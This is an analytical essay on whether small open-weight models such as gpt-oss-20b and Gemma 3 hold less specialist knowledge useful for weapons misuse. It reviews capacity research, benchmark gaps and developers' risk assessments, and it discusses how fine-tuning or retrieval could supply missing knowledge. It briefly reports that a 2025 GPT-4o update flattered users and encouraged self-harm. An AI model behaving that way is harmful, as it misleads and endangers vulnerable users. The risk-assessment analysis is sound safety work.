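# Specialized Domain Knowledge in Small Open-Weight Models and the Risk of Misuse

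## Why a small model might be less useful for misuse

A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Some developers keep these parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model, but an open-weight model has published parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A small model, meaning one with up to about 30 billion parameters in total, runs on a single consumer or workstation graphics card, so its user needs neither a data centre nor an account with a provider.

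A developer who publishes a model's parameters loses control of several safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), users can switch off any filter released with the model, retrain the model and share copies, and no one monitors what they ask it to do. When outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version, but a developer cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

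Before a release, assessors try to judge how people might misuse a model, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some assessments of small models rely on the argument that these models hold fewer facts than large ones and so are less useful to someone who wants to do harm with biology or chemistry. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

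### Facts and reasoning

Parametric knowledge is the facts a model can state from its parameters alone. Closed-book tests measure it by asking questions without supplying any text that contains the answer. Reasoning skill is separate and includes following an argument, writing a program, and working through a calculation.

Knowledge and reasoning respond differently to model size. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine computing budgets and tested whether more parameters or more training text made better use of each budget. Extra parameters helped more with knowledge questions, while extra text helped more with code, their stand-in for reasoning. The difference persisted when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training text, and they suspect that facts are harder to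 compress than code.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher at the company Pine AI, examined the same split in published models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning benchmarks, but Li detected no difference between newer and older models of the same size in how many obscure facts they hold. He argues that a model must store such facts because it cannot derive, for example, the founding year of a student contest from general principles.

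Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any given word, and developers often advertise this smaller, active number. In his data, the total number predicted factual knowledge better. The probe questions are mostly about institutions, places and computer scientists, though, so how well the pattern carries over to laboratory biology is a guess.

### From parameters to uplift

One argument is that a small model may be less useful for misuse because its parameters can hold only so many facts. Expert facts are rare in training text, so they are the first that a small model fails to learn. It then gives wrong or vague answers to expert questions, which are little help to someone planning harm.

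Researchers have known for some years that language models have the most trouble with rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from ten to ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, they deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. It did markedly worse on questions that had lost many documents. Small models had trouble even with common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 supporting documents, the 560-million-parameter BLOOM had less than a quarter of the 176-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

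More recent work complicates this, because a model may fail a question even when it has stored the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separated missing facts from unrecalled ones by giving a model the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checking whether it could complete the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Both of those models are small, so small models can differ widely in how much they store. Failures to recall stored facts grew more common over the same range, peaking at 40%, or 33% when the model reasoned before answering. An ordinary closed-book test therefore understates what a model has stored, and a patient questioner might get more out of it than the score suggests. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, however, and results for expert material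 should be worse.

When a model lacks a fact, it can admit this or guess, and models that know more do not necessarily guess less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 expert questions, with instructions to abstain when unsure. The two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each got 39% right. On the remaining questions, they gave wrong answers 64% and 81% of the time, respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. For limiting misuse, a confident wrong answer may be better than an admission of ignorance, because it wastes the user's time. An expert would catch the error, but an expert also needs the model less.

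The last step depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than with the other means available. Suppose a hundred beginners each have a weekend to tune a piano using library books, videos and a search engine, and 20 succeed. Of another hundred who also have a small language model, 24 succeed. The uplift is 4 in 100, however knowledgeable the model sounded. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow. If a model published last year had already raised the number of successes to 23, the new release adds one in a hundred. If the task were harmful, a release decision should weigh that one additional success.

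*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps as specifying the threat, establishing the existing risk, establishing the existing defences, showing what the release would add, judging how hard the addition would be to defend against, and stating the uncertainties. Using this framework, the first paper found that research at the time could not properly characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons. A low score on a knowledge test provides only part of the evidence for one of the six steps.

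### Two ways round the deficit, and a prior question

A user can supply facts that a model lacks through retrieval, which means giving it documents from a search engine or a stored collection while it answers. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that retrieval reduced models' dependence on training documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without hazardous biology could still use such information when it was included in their input. However, Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to understand a field's context and acronyms to search it efficiently, so missing knowledge also makes retrieval harder.

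The other route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Users of an open-weight model don't need anyone's permission to do this. If the model has the capacity to hold the missing facts, a user might be able to add them this way.

Lack of knowledge may not be what holds a misuser back. Beginning piano tuners can look up the correct pitch of every string in a table, but most of them lack the feel of the tuning pin, which no table can teach. If biology is similar, and the obstacle is tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down), then the gaps in a small model's knowledge hardly matter, because a large model would not help much either. The small model would pose no great danger, but its size would not be the reason.

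### How much seven billion parameters can hold

The first step of the argument can be checked with a rough calculation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models stored by training them only on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a randomly drawn birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, a model could not infer them. For example, recording a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, or yes-or-no choices. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

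Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of model sizes and shapes, provided that training showed each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. They estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but they did not measure it.

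Compare one specialised field. In their heaviest retraining tests, O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens of biology text with misuse potential, which gives some idea of the size of a domain corpus. A token is a word or a piece of one, roughly four characters of English. Allow one bit of information per character, a common rule of thumb for English prose, and the corpus comes to

300 million tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 1.2 billion bits,

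or a little under 9% of what the model can hold. Technical prose full of names and numbers probably compresses less well; at two bits a character the share is 17%. On the other hand, the sum counts wording as well as facts, and a user needs only the facts.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is the weakest number here. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at about 3.6, but they trained on random strings and measured how far the model could compress them, not whether it could answer questions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random data in a different set-up and got about 0.8. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves report lower values under less favourable conditions. Every row of the table is an extrapolation to 7 billion parameters.

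| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 7 billion parameters | Share filled by 1.2 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 5% |
| Invented facts, each shown 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 14 billion bits | 9% |
| Invented facts, each shown 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 7 billion bits | 17% |
| Random data, other set-up (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 5.6 billion bits | 21% |
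| Parameters compressed to 4 bits each after training (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits | 24% |
| Shown 100 times, among seven times as much junk text (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits | does not fit |

In every row but the last, the corpus fits in the model with plenty of capacity to spare. Some capacity has to go to grammar and reasoning, so the corpus takes up a larger share of what remains than the table shows, but the margin is wide enough to allow for much of this. A 7-billion-parameter model can hold the specialist literature of one field, though not of every field at once. Limited capacity therefore limits breadth far more than depth in a single subject, and a misuser is likely to care about a single subject.

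### Room for facts, and facts learned

The bottom row of the table most resembles ordinary training, because general-purpose models learn from huge scrapes of the web in which any one specialism is a tiny part. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model stored a twentieth of what it had stored without the junk. Showing each fact 1,000 times cut the loss to a factor of 1.3, which suggests that the model had room for more of the useful facts but that training had used it for other things.

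*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of facts a small model memorises can jump abruptly as their share of the training data rises. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text in varying proportions. Models of 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of them when the share reached 40%. Below the threshold, longer training did not help. A 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography some 3,000 times and still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, because a model has limited capacity and training fills it with whatever most improves prediction over the whole mix. In a small model, the common patterns of web text take up all the capacity until the facts become frequent enough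 to be worth learning. Larger models reach that point at a lower share.

Models learn well-known facts more easily than invented ones because well-known facts appear on many web pages besides the reference work they came from. Most obscure technical details do not. A small general-purpose model may therefore well know almost nothing about a specialism that would fill only a tenth of its capacity. The argument from limited capacity is sound to this extent, but it applies only to the model as released. Fine-tuning on text from one field raises that field's share of the training data, which had been too small for the model to learn the facts. Evidence that small models know little therefore does not answer the objection that fine-tuning could add the missing knowledge.

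### What a proxy benchmark measures

Testing can show whether a particular model has learned a particular field, but publishing a list of truly dangerous questions with answers would itself be dangerous. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge that they think accompanies dangerous capability. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of around four thousand four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote questions on precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The biology part is called WMDP-Bio.

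According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. But a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

A closed-book multiple-choice test cannot measure uplift, because no person takes part, or tacit knowledge, because it involves no laboratory work. The multiple-choice format also makes a small model look better informed than it is, which errs on the side of caution. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognise among four options an answer they cannot produce unprompted, and O'Brien and colleagues had to correct for WMDP-Bio questions that models could answer by shortcuts. The closed-book format errs the other way, because a low score reflects only what the model can recall with its original parameters, and the user of an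 open-weight model can give it reference material or fine-tune it.

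## gpt-oss at two sizes, and what the smaller one loses

The ideal way to measure what a model loses by being small is to train the same model at two sizes and give both the same tests. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models together. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters and needs an 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics card.

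According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models on text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It removed hazardous biosecurity material from this text with a filter it had already used for GPT-4o. It then trained both models to reason before answering, using methods similar to those it used for o3. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

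### Total and active parameters

Both models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to four of them. The smaller model has 24 layers of 32 experts, and the larger has 36 layers of 128. Each token therefore uses 3.6 billion parameters in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. These active parameters determine how much computation a token requires, but how much the model can store depends on its total parameters, because different tokens go to different experts.

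The larger model has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller but only 1.4 times the active ones, so the two differ much more in storage than in calculation per token. This makes them a good test of whether storage is what small models lack. Li's survey gives a rough forecast, because each tenfold increase in total parameters went with 15.9 more percentage points on his factual questions. The step from 20.9 to 116.8 billion is about three quarters of a tenfold increase, so the expected gap is

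log₁₀(116.8 / 20.9) × 15.9 = 0.75 × 15.9 ≈ 12 points.

If only active parameters mattered, the same formula would give a gap of about 2 points. The forecast is imprecise, since Li's 90% interval for a single model works out to about 8 points either way.

### From competition maths to plain facts

OpenAI's tests range from problems that require few facts to questions that require only factual recall. AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, takes ingenuity and long calculation but little knowledge beyond the syllabus. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam collects very difficult expert questions from many fields, including mathematics. In HealthBench Hard, a model replies to difficult health conversations, and a grader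 checks its replies against physicians' criteria. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers, and PersonQA consists of similar questions about people. OpenAI ran both without web access.

| Test, without tools | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap in points | Smaller model's score as a share of the larger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 0.8 | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 80.1 | 8.6 | 89% |
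| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.9 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 73% |
| HealthBench Hard | 10.8 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 36% |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 15.5 | 29.8 | 14.3 | 52% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 6.7 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 40% |

The first four rows are scores at high reasoning effort. OpenAI gives no effort level for the last two.

The smaller model loses a negligible share of the larger model's score in competition maths and a moderate share in graduate science. On SimpleQA, it gets fewer than half as many questions right. The gaps on the two fact tests are close to the 12 points that Li's line predicts from total parameters, and far from the 2 points it would predict from active parameters.

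Measured in points, Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit the order, probably because its questions are too hard for either model to answer many of them. Li found a similar pattern across his grades of obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 points on the easiest grade, where even small models do well, 30 points on the fourth grade and 2 on the hardest. Extra size helps most with moderately obscure facts. On the most obscure expert details, the larger gpt-oss model may do little better than the smaller one.

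The smaller model also left only about 2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered. It answered 91.4% incorrectly, against 78.2% for the larger model, and a user with no other source would have trouble picking out the 6.7% it got right. On PersonQA, the smaller model declined to answer almost a third of the questions, so its rate of wrong answers was much closer to the larger model's, at 53.2% against 49.1%.

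HealthBench Hard has the widest gap, but it is a weaker measure of knowledge than the fact tests because a reply can lose marks for being incomplete or badly judged as well as for being wrong. The smaller model also does badly on some tests that require hardly any outside knowledge. In Tau-Bench Retail, where the model acts as a shop's customer-service agent and can call functions, the smaller model scored 54.8 and the larger one 67.8. On Aider Polyglot, a programming test, the smaller model scored 34.2 and the larger one 44.4, though the two were nearly level on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, at 60.7 and 62.4. Missing facts can hardly explain the Tau-Bench result, so small models seem to lose something else too, perhaps reliability over many steps.

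MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that professional translators put into 14 languages, gives better evidence that a smaller model loses rare material first. At high effort, the gap between the models is 3.4 to 6.4 points in twelve of these languages, but 11.6 points in Swahili and 12.3 in Yoruba. The questions require the same facts and reasoning in every language, so the wider gaps are probably due to how little Swahili and Yoruba the models had seen. Their training text was mostly English, and there is relatively little text in either language online. However, this result concerns knowledge of a language, and knowledge of specialist biology may not follow the same pattern.

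### What longer reasoning recovers

The near-tie in competition maths depends on the effort setting. The next table gives the larger model's lead in points, and a negative number means the smaller model was ahead.

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 13.3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 15.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
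| GPQA Diamond, with tools | 10.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 13.8 | 14.0 | 19.2 |

At low effort, the smaller model is well behind in maths, but it catches up by reasoning for longer, using more than 20,000 tokens on an average AIME problem. The gap closes partly because neither model can score above 100. On GPQA Diamond, where scores are further from the maximum, longer reasoning reduces the gap only slightly, and on HealthBench Hard the gap grows. Someone running the small model at home can make up for weaker reasoning by waiting longer for an answer, but this helps much less with missing knowledge.

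Reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found this effect in every model it covered, with larger benefits for the less capable ones, so scores at high reasoning effort reflect both knowledge and reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step added only 1.1 and 1.3 points to its recall on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points, but no gain on the most obscure facts. These gains are much smaller than the gaps of 10 and 14 points between the two gpt-oss models on SimpleQA and PersonQA.

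### What tools change

At high effort, tools cut the larger model's lead from 4.0 to 1.7 points on Humanity's Last Exam and from 8.6 to 6.7 on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's documents don't establish whether the smaller model narrowed the gap by looking up information it lacked. The model card describes a web browser, an environment for running Python code, and developer-defined functions, but doesn't specify which of these the models had in the "with tools" rows. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions web search and Python as examples of tools, also without matching them to scores.

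Code alone could explain the improvement on AIME, where there is little to look up, and some of the improvement on science questions that involve calculation. On GPQA Diamond, tools added 2.7 points to the smaller model's score and 0.8 to the larger one's. If the models did have a browser, it did little to close the knowledge gap, although these questions are hard to answer even with a search engine. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains were 6.4 and 4.1 points. With a browser, the models might have found some of that exam's answers online. OpenAI describes blocking certain websites and checking for this kind of cheating in its biology tests, but mentions no such checks for its general tests.

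Tools narrowed the gap between the two models on Humanity's Last Exam only at high reasoning effort. At low effort they widened it from 1.0 to 2.8 points, and at medium effort from 1.6 to 2.5. The effect is clearer on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, where at low effort a terminal for running code lowered the smaller model's rating from 1366 to 1251 but raised the larger model's from 1595 to 1653. The smaller model needs a good deal of reasoning before tools help it, so its score with tools depends on how much it reasons as well as on what the tools can find.

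OpenAI's product page makes these differences easy to miss. It lists Humanity's Last Exam scores with tools next to GPQA Diamond scores without tools, so the smaller model looks closer to the larger one on the exam than it is when both answer from memory.

### A difference in training as well as size

OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the larger model and almost ten times fewer to train the smaller one. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The larger model has 1.4 times as many active parameters, so if the chips ran about as efficiently for both, the larger model processed around seven times as much text. This figure is inferred, because OpenAI has published no token count beyond "trillions". According to the abstract of the model card (Agarwal, Watkins et al., 2025),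 training also involved large-scale distillation, meaning training on the outputs of another model. How much distillation each model received is unknown.

The smaller model may therefore have less factual knowledge partly because its training included fewer repetitions of each fact, which further training could fix more easily than a lack of capacity. However, developers have trained small models on more and more text since 2023, and Li looked for a gain in factual knowledge at a given size but found none. This suggests that size accounts for a large part of the gap, but the gpt-oss scores are not enough to determine how large.

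### Biology and chemistry in other comparisons

Comparisons from 2026 mostly support the general pattern. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they sorted by whether most questions required recall or reasoning. Within model families, larger models improved more reliably on the knowledge benchmarks than on the reasoning ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one answer. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which a model recalled all the verified answers rose from 1.65% at 2 billion parameters to 32.27% at 397 billion. The difference almost disappears for common knowledge. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), the two gpt-oss models scored 96% and 98% on secondary-school science.

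The chemistry results are harder to interpret. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) ran both gpt-oss models ten times on GPQA questions. In physics the smaller model scored 91.6% and the larger 94.5%, but in chemistry they scored 43.7% and 65.9%. The much wider gap in chemistry looks like missing knowledge, since chemistry depends more on remembered reactions and properties. Lin and Huang instead credit the larger model's better reasoning, particularly its use of a problem's constraints to rule out wrong answers. They based this on having another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare the two models' reasoning on questions that the larger one got right much more often.

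Their method could hardly have produced a different conclusion, because the instructions told Gemini to describe each advantage as a universal reasoning skill, and the five error categories did not include ignorance of a fact. Even so, some of the chemistry gap probably is due to reasoning. *MolecularIQ* (2026) posed questions about molecules that can be answered from their structure, so a model needs few memorised facts. At high reasoning effort, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 49.3% on simple molecules, compared with 55.2% for the larger one, and 24.9% compared with 34.9% on the most complex. At medium effort, the two scored almost the same on all but the most complex molecules.

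The gap is again substantial in medicine. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports mean scores of 0.459 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.334 for gpt-oss-20b, both at medium effort. The smaller model's score is 27% lower (the paper gives 37.4% because it uses the smaller score as the base). Reviewing a patient's medication takes both knowledge of drugs and careful reading of a record, so this result also can't show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge.

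In two tests, the smaller model scored higher. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), a chemistry model with 26 billion parameters scored 28.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 30.1%. The exam questions include images, and the paper suggests that the models' training had concentrated on perception. In *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), gpt-oss-20b scored 69% on MMLU, the English original of the translated exam, and gpt-oss-120b scored 66%. OpenAI reports 85.3% for the smaller model and 90.0% for the larger at high effort, and 80.4% and 85.9% at low effort. The independent scores are 11 to 20 points below OpenAI's low-effort scores, so the smaller model's lead more likely comes from how the testers ran the models than from a real advantage.

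None of these tests measures misuse, and there is little direct evidence on hazardous knowledge in the smaller model. OpenAI ran its biological-risk tests on gpt-oss-120b, including versions it had fine-tuned as an attacker might. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a WMDP-Bio score of 86.3% for the larger model but none for the smaller one. A score for gpt-oss-20b might look reassuringly low or worryingly high, depending mostly on the test's format. On MMLU, which like WMDP-Bio offers four options per question, the smaller model trails by 4.7 points. A similar gap on WMDP-Bio would put its score at about 82%.

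Amazon's tests suggest that this is plausible. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the Lite model scored about 82% on WMDP-Bio, two points below the Premier model, and beat it on the chemistry questions by 71% to 66%. Amazon does not give the sizes of these models, and the Lite model belongs to a newer generation. If gpt-oss-20b did score 82%, an assessor who saw only the multiple-choice results would think the two gpt-oss models were nearly equal, although the smaller one answers only 40% as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

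## How Google and other developers judged their small models

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 as a family of open-weight models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest can run on a phone and the largest on a single graphics card. Google tested the models' knowledge of CBRN weapons and found little. It also gave two reasons for the release that do not depend on the models' knowledge: testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones, and larger open models were already available. These reasons can be wrong independently of one another. Google did not repeat any of them in the technical report or model card for Gemma 4, which it released a year later.

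### A verdict without scores

Google chose a short set of safety tests for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google reserves in-depth testing of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. Google added a CBRN test because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessor.

Google tested the models with closed-ended knowledge questions. For biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, it used its own multiple-choice questions. For chemistry, it used questions on chemical hazards by Macknight, Aung and Gomes, which the bibliography lists as a personal communication, so outsiders cannot look up either set. Google reported the result in a single sentence, which describes the models' knowledge in these domains as "low".

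Google's "low" could mean close to guessing, or well above guessing but below an expert or a larger model. The safety section of the report gives no scores, number of questions or threshold for a result that would have worried Google. Scores would make the rating easier to interpret. For example, WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the public WMDP benchmark, has 408 questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 25% of them right. A score of 27% would show that a model knows almost nothing, and a score of 70% that it knows a good deal. The safety section also gives a single verdict for all four sizes, although the largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest.

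Google tested the instruction-tuned versions, which it had trained to follow requests and avoid harmful content, but it also published the pre-trained versions, which lack this training. If the tested models refused some questions and Google counted refusals as wrong answers, the result would understate their knowledge. The safety section doesn't cover whether this happened, and it mentions no tests with retrieval or after fine-tuning on relevant text.

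*Introducing Gemma 3*, the launch announcement (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), went further than the technical report by stating that the tests indicated "a low risk level". The published description of the tests supports a finding of low knowledge, but not one of low risk.

Amazon has been more open about its results, publishing WMDP scores for its closed Nova models. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, it concluded that the Lite model's hazardous knowledge was in the range typical of frontier models. A developer can evidently publish such scores without revealing dangerous information.

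### Why the verdict is plausible

Google's report on the previous generation, *Gemma 2* (2024), describes the same kind of test and also calls the models' knowledge low. Google's general scores suggest that knowledge of hazardous subjects may not have grown much in Gemma 3, even though it was much better at science.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
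|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.6 | 48.0 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.3 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 40.9 | 42.4 | 64.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 14.7 | 43.6 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 79.1 |
| SimpleQA | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 44.3 |

From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model gained 33 points in mathematics but less than one point on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by 20 points in mathematics but answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a larger closed model from Google, was less than 3 points ahead of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in mathematics but answered more than four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

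This is the pattern Li found in open-weight models generally. If it also holds for weapons-related subjects, Google's assessment of "low" is believable, and higher science scores were a poor reason to expect much more hazardous knowledge. They still justified running the test, because better reasoning can make the same knowledge more useful.

The test format also supports Google's judgement. Multiple-choice scores overstate what small models know, so a low score is strong evidence that a model lacks the knowledge tested.

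The scores don't show why the models have little domain knowledge. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion, so the smaller model had both less text to learn from and less capacity. Google also filtered the training data for safety, but the report doesn't specify whether it removed hazardous biology or chemistry, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The cause matters to an assessor because fine-tuning can teach a model material that was missing from its training data, but it can't increase the model's capacity.

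### Knowledge the user can supply

According to the report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google uses multiple-choice tests because it assumes that a model that cannot answer the questions properly is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. The questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a malicious actor.

But a malicious actor may not need the model to supply this information. Someone who has found a relevant paper can ask a model to explain it, and a closed-book test cannot measure how well the model would explain it.

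Developers expect people to give small models documents to work with for ordinary purposes. Meta's model card for *Llama 3.2 1B* lists "agentic applications like knowledge retrieval and summarization" among the intended uses of its instruction-tuned models. A test without documents therefore omits one of the model's main uses. The card also prohibits illegal uses and uses that violate Meta's acceptable use policy. These terms give Meta legal grounds to complain about misuse but do not prevent it on a user's own computer.

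Google used a broader method for Gemini 2.5 than the one it described for Gemma 3, even though it cannot recall Gemma once people have downloaded it. For Gemini, Google asked both multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process. Specialists in biological, radiological and nuclear risks judged the open-ended answers, but Google ran no such assessment for chemistry. Open-ended questions are closer to what a user would ask, and they can show whether a model gives a usable explanation or only recognises the right term.

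### From a stronger model to a weaker one

Google's second reason is a rule of thumb. If a developer has thoroughly tested a powerful model and found that it gives little help with weapons, repeating the tests on every smaller related model seems unnecessary. Without this rule, Google would have needed a full assessment of four model sizes, each in pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions.

The inference is sound if the stronger model is at least as good as the weaker one at everything relevant, and if its tests cover the conditions in which people will use the weaker one, but neither is guaranteed.

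Capability does not always follow size or price. Nova 2.0 Lite's lead over Nova Premier in chemistry suggests this, but only weakly. The lead is 5 points on 408 questions, or about 20 questions, and chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between two equally good models. GPQA Diamond results provide clearer evidence. The testing company Artificial Analysis collected them, and The Decoder reported them in *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 80.6%, ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 76.2%, with about a thirteenth of the parameters. An assessor who cleared every smaller model based on tests of gpt-oss-120b would have wrongly assumed that it was better at science questions than Qwen3.5 9B. Judging smaller models by tests of a larger one works best within one family and generation, where the models share training data and methods and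 differ mainly in size.

The second condition is a problem whenever the stronger model is closed and the weaker one is open. Testing a closed model in normal use doesn't show what happens when someone retrains a smaller relative on specialist text. For the inference to work, the developer would have to test the stronger model with its safeguards removed and with further training. Google's report on Gemma 3 doesn't name the more capable model Google had in mind, so readers can't check how closely the conditions matched.

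Developers can use a stronger model's test results to rule out dangerous capabilities in a weaker one only if those results are reassuring. By July 2025, Google still judged that Gemini 2.5 fell short of the critical capability level for CBRN in its safety framework. But it also found that the model had accurate and detailed technical capabilities that could lower barriers for actors with few resources at several stages. As the best models come closer to a developer's limits, their results become less useful for ruling out danger in weaker models, which then need tests of their own. A bad result for a large model would not show that a small one was dangerous.

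Farabet and Warkentin explained that Google often uses tests of more capable models to help assess weaker ones, but that it checked Gemma 3 specifically because the model performed better in science. This approach is sensible as long as the developer also checks later models that show similar gains in science.

### Larger open models already available

The third reason concerns marginal risk. Google expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger, powerful open models already existed. The chatbot ranking that Google reproduced in the same report included open models such as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. If size predicts factual knowledge, someone looking for obscure facts would have done better with one of these larger models.

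This reason still holds against objections that defeat the first. Even if fine-tuning could give Gemma 3 all the knowledge it lacks, a determined person could have fine-tuned one of the larger open models instead, so Gemma 3 would still have added little. The same is true of retrieval, since the larger models could also read documents.

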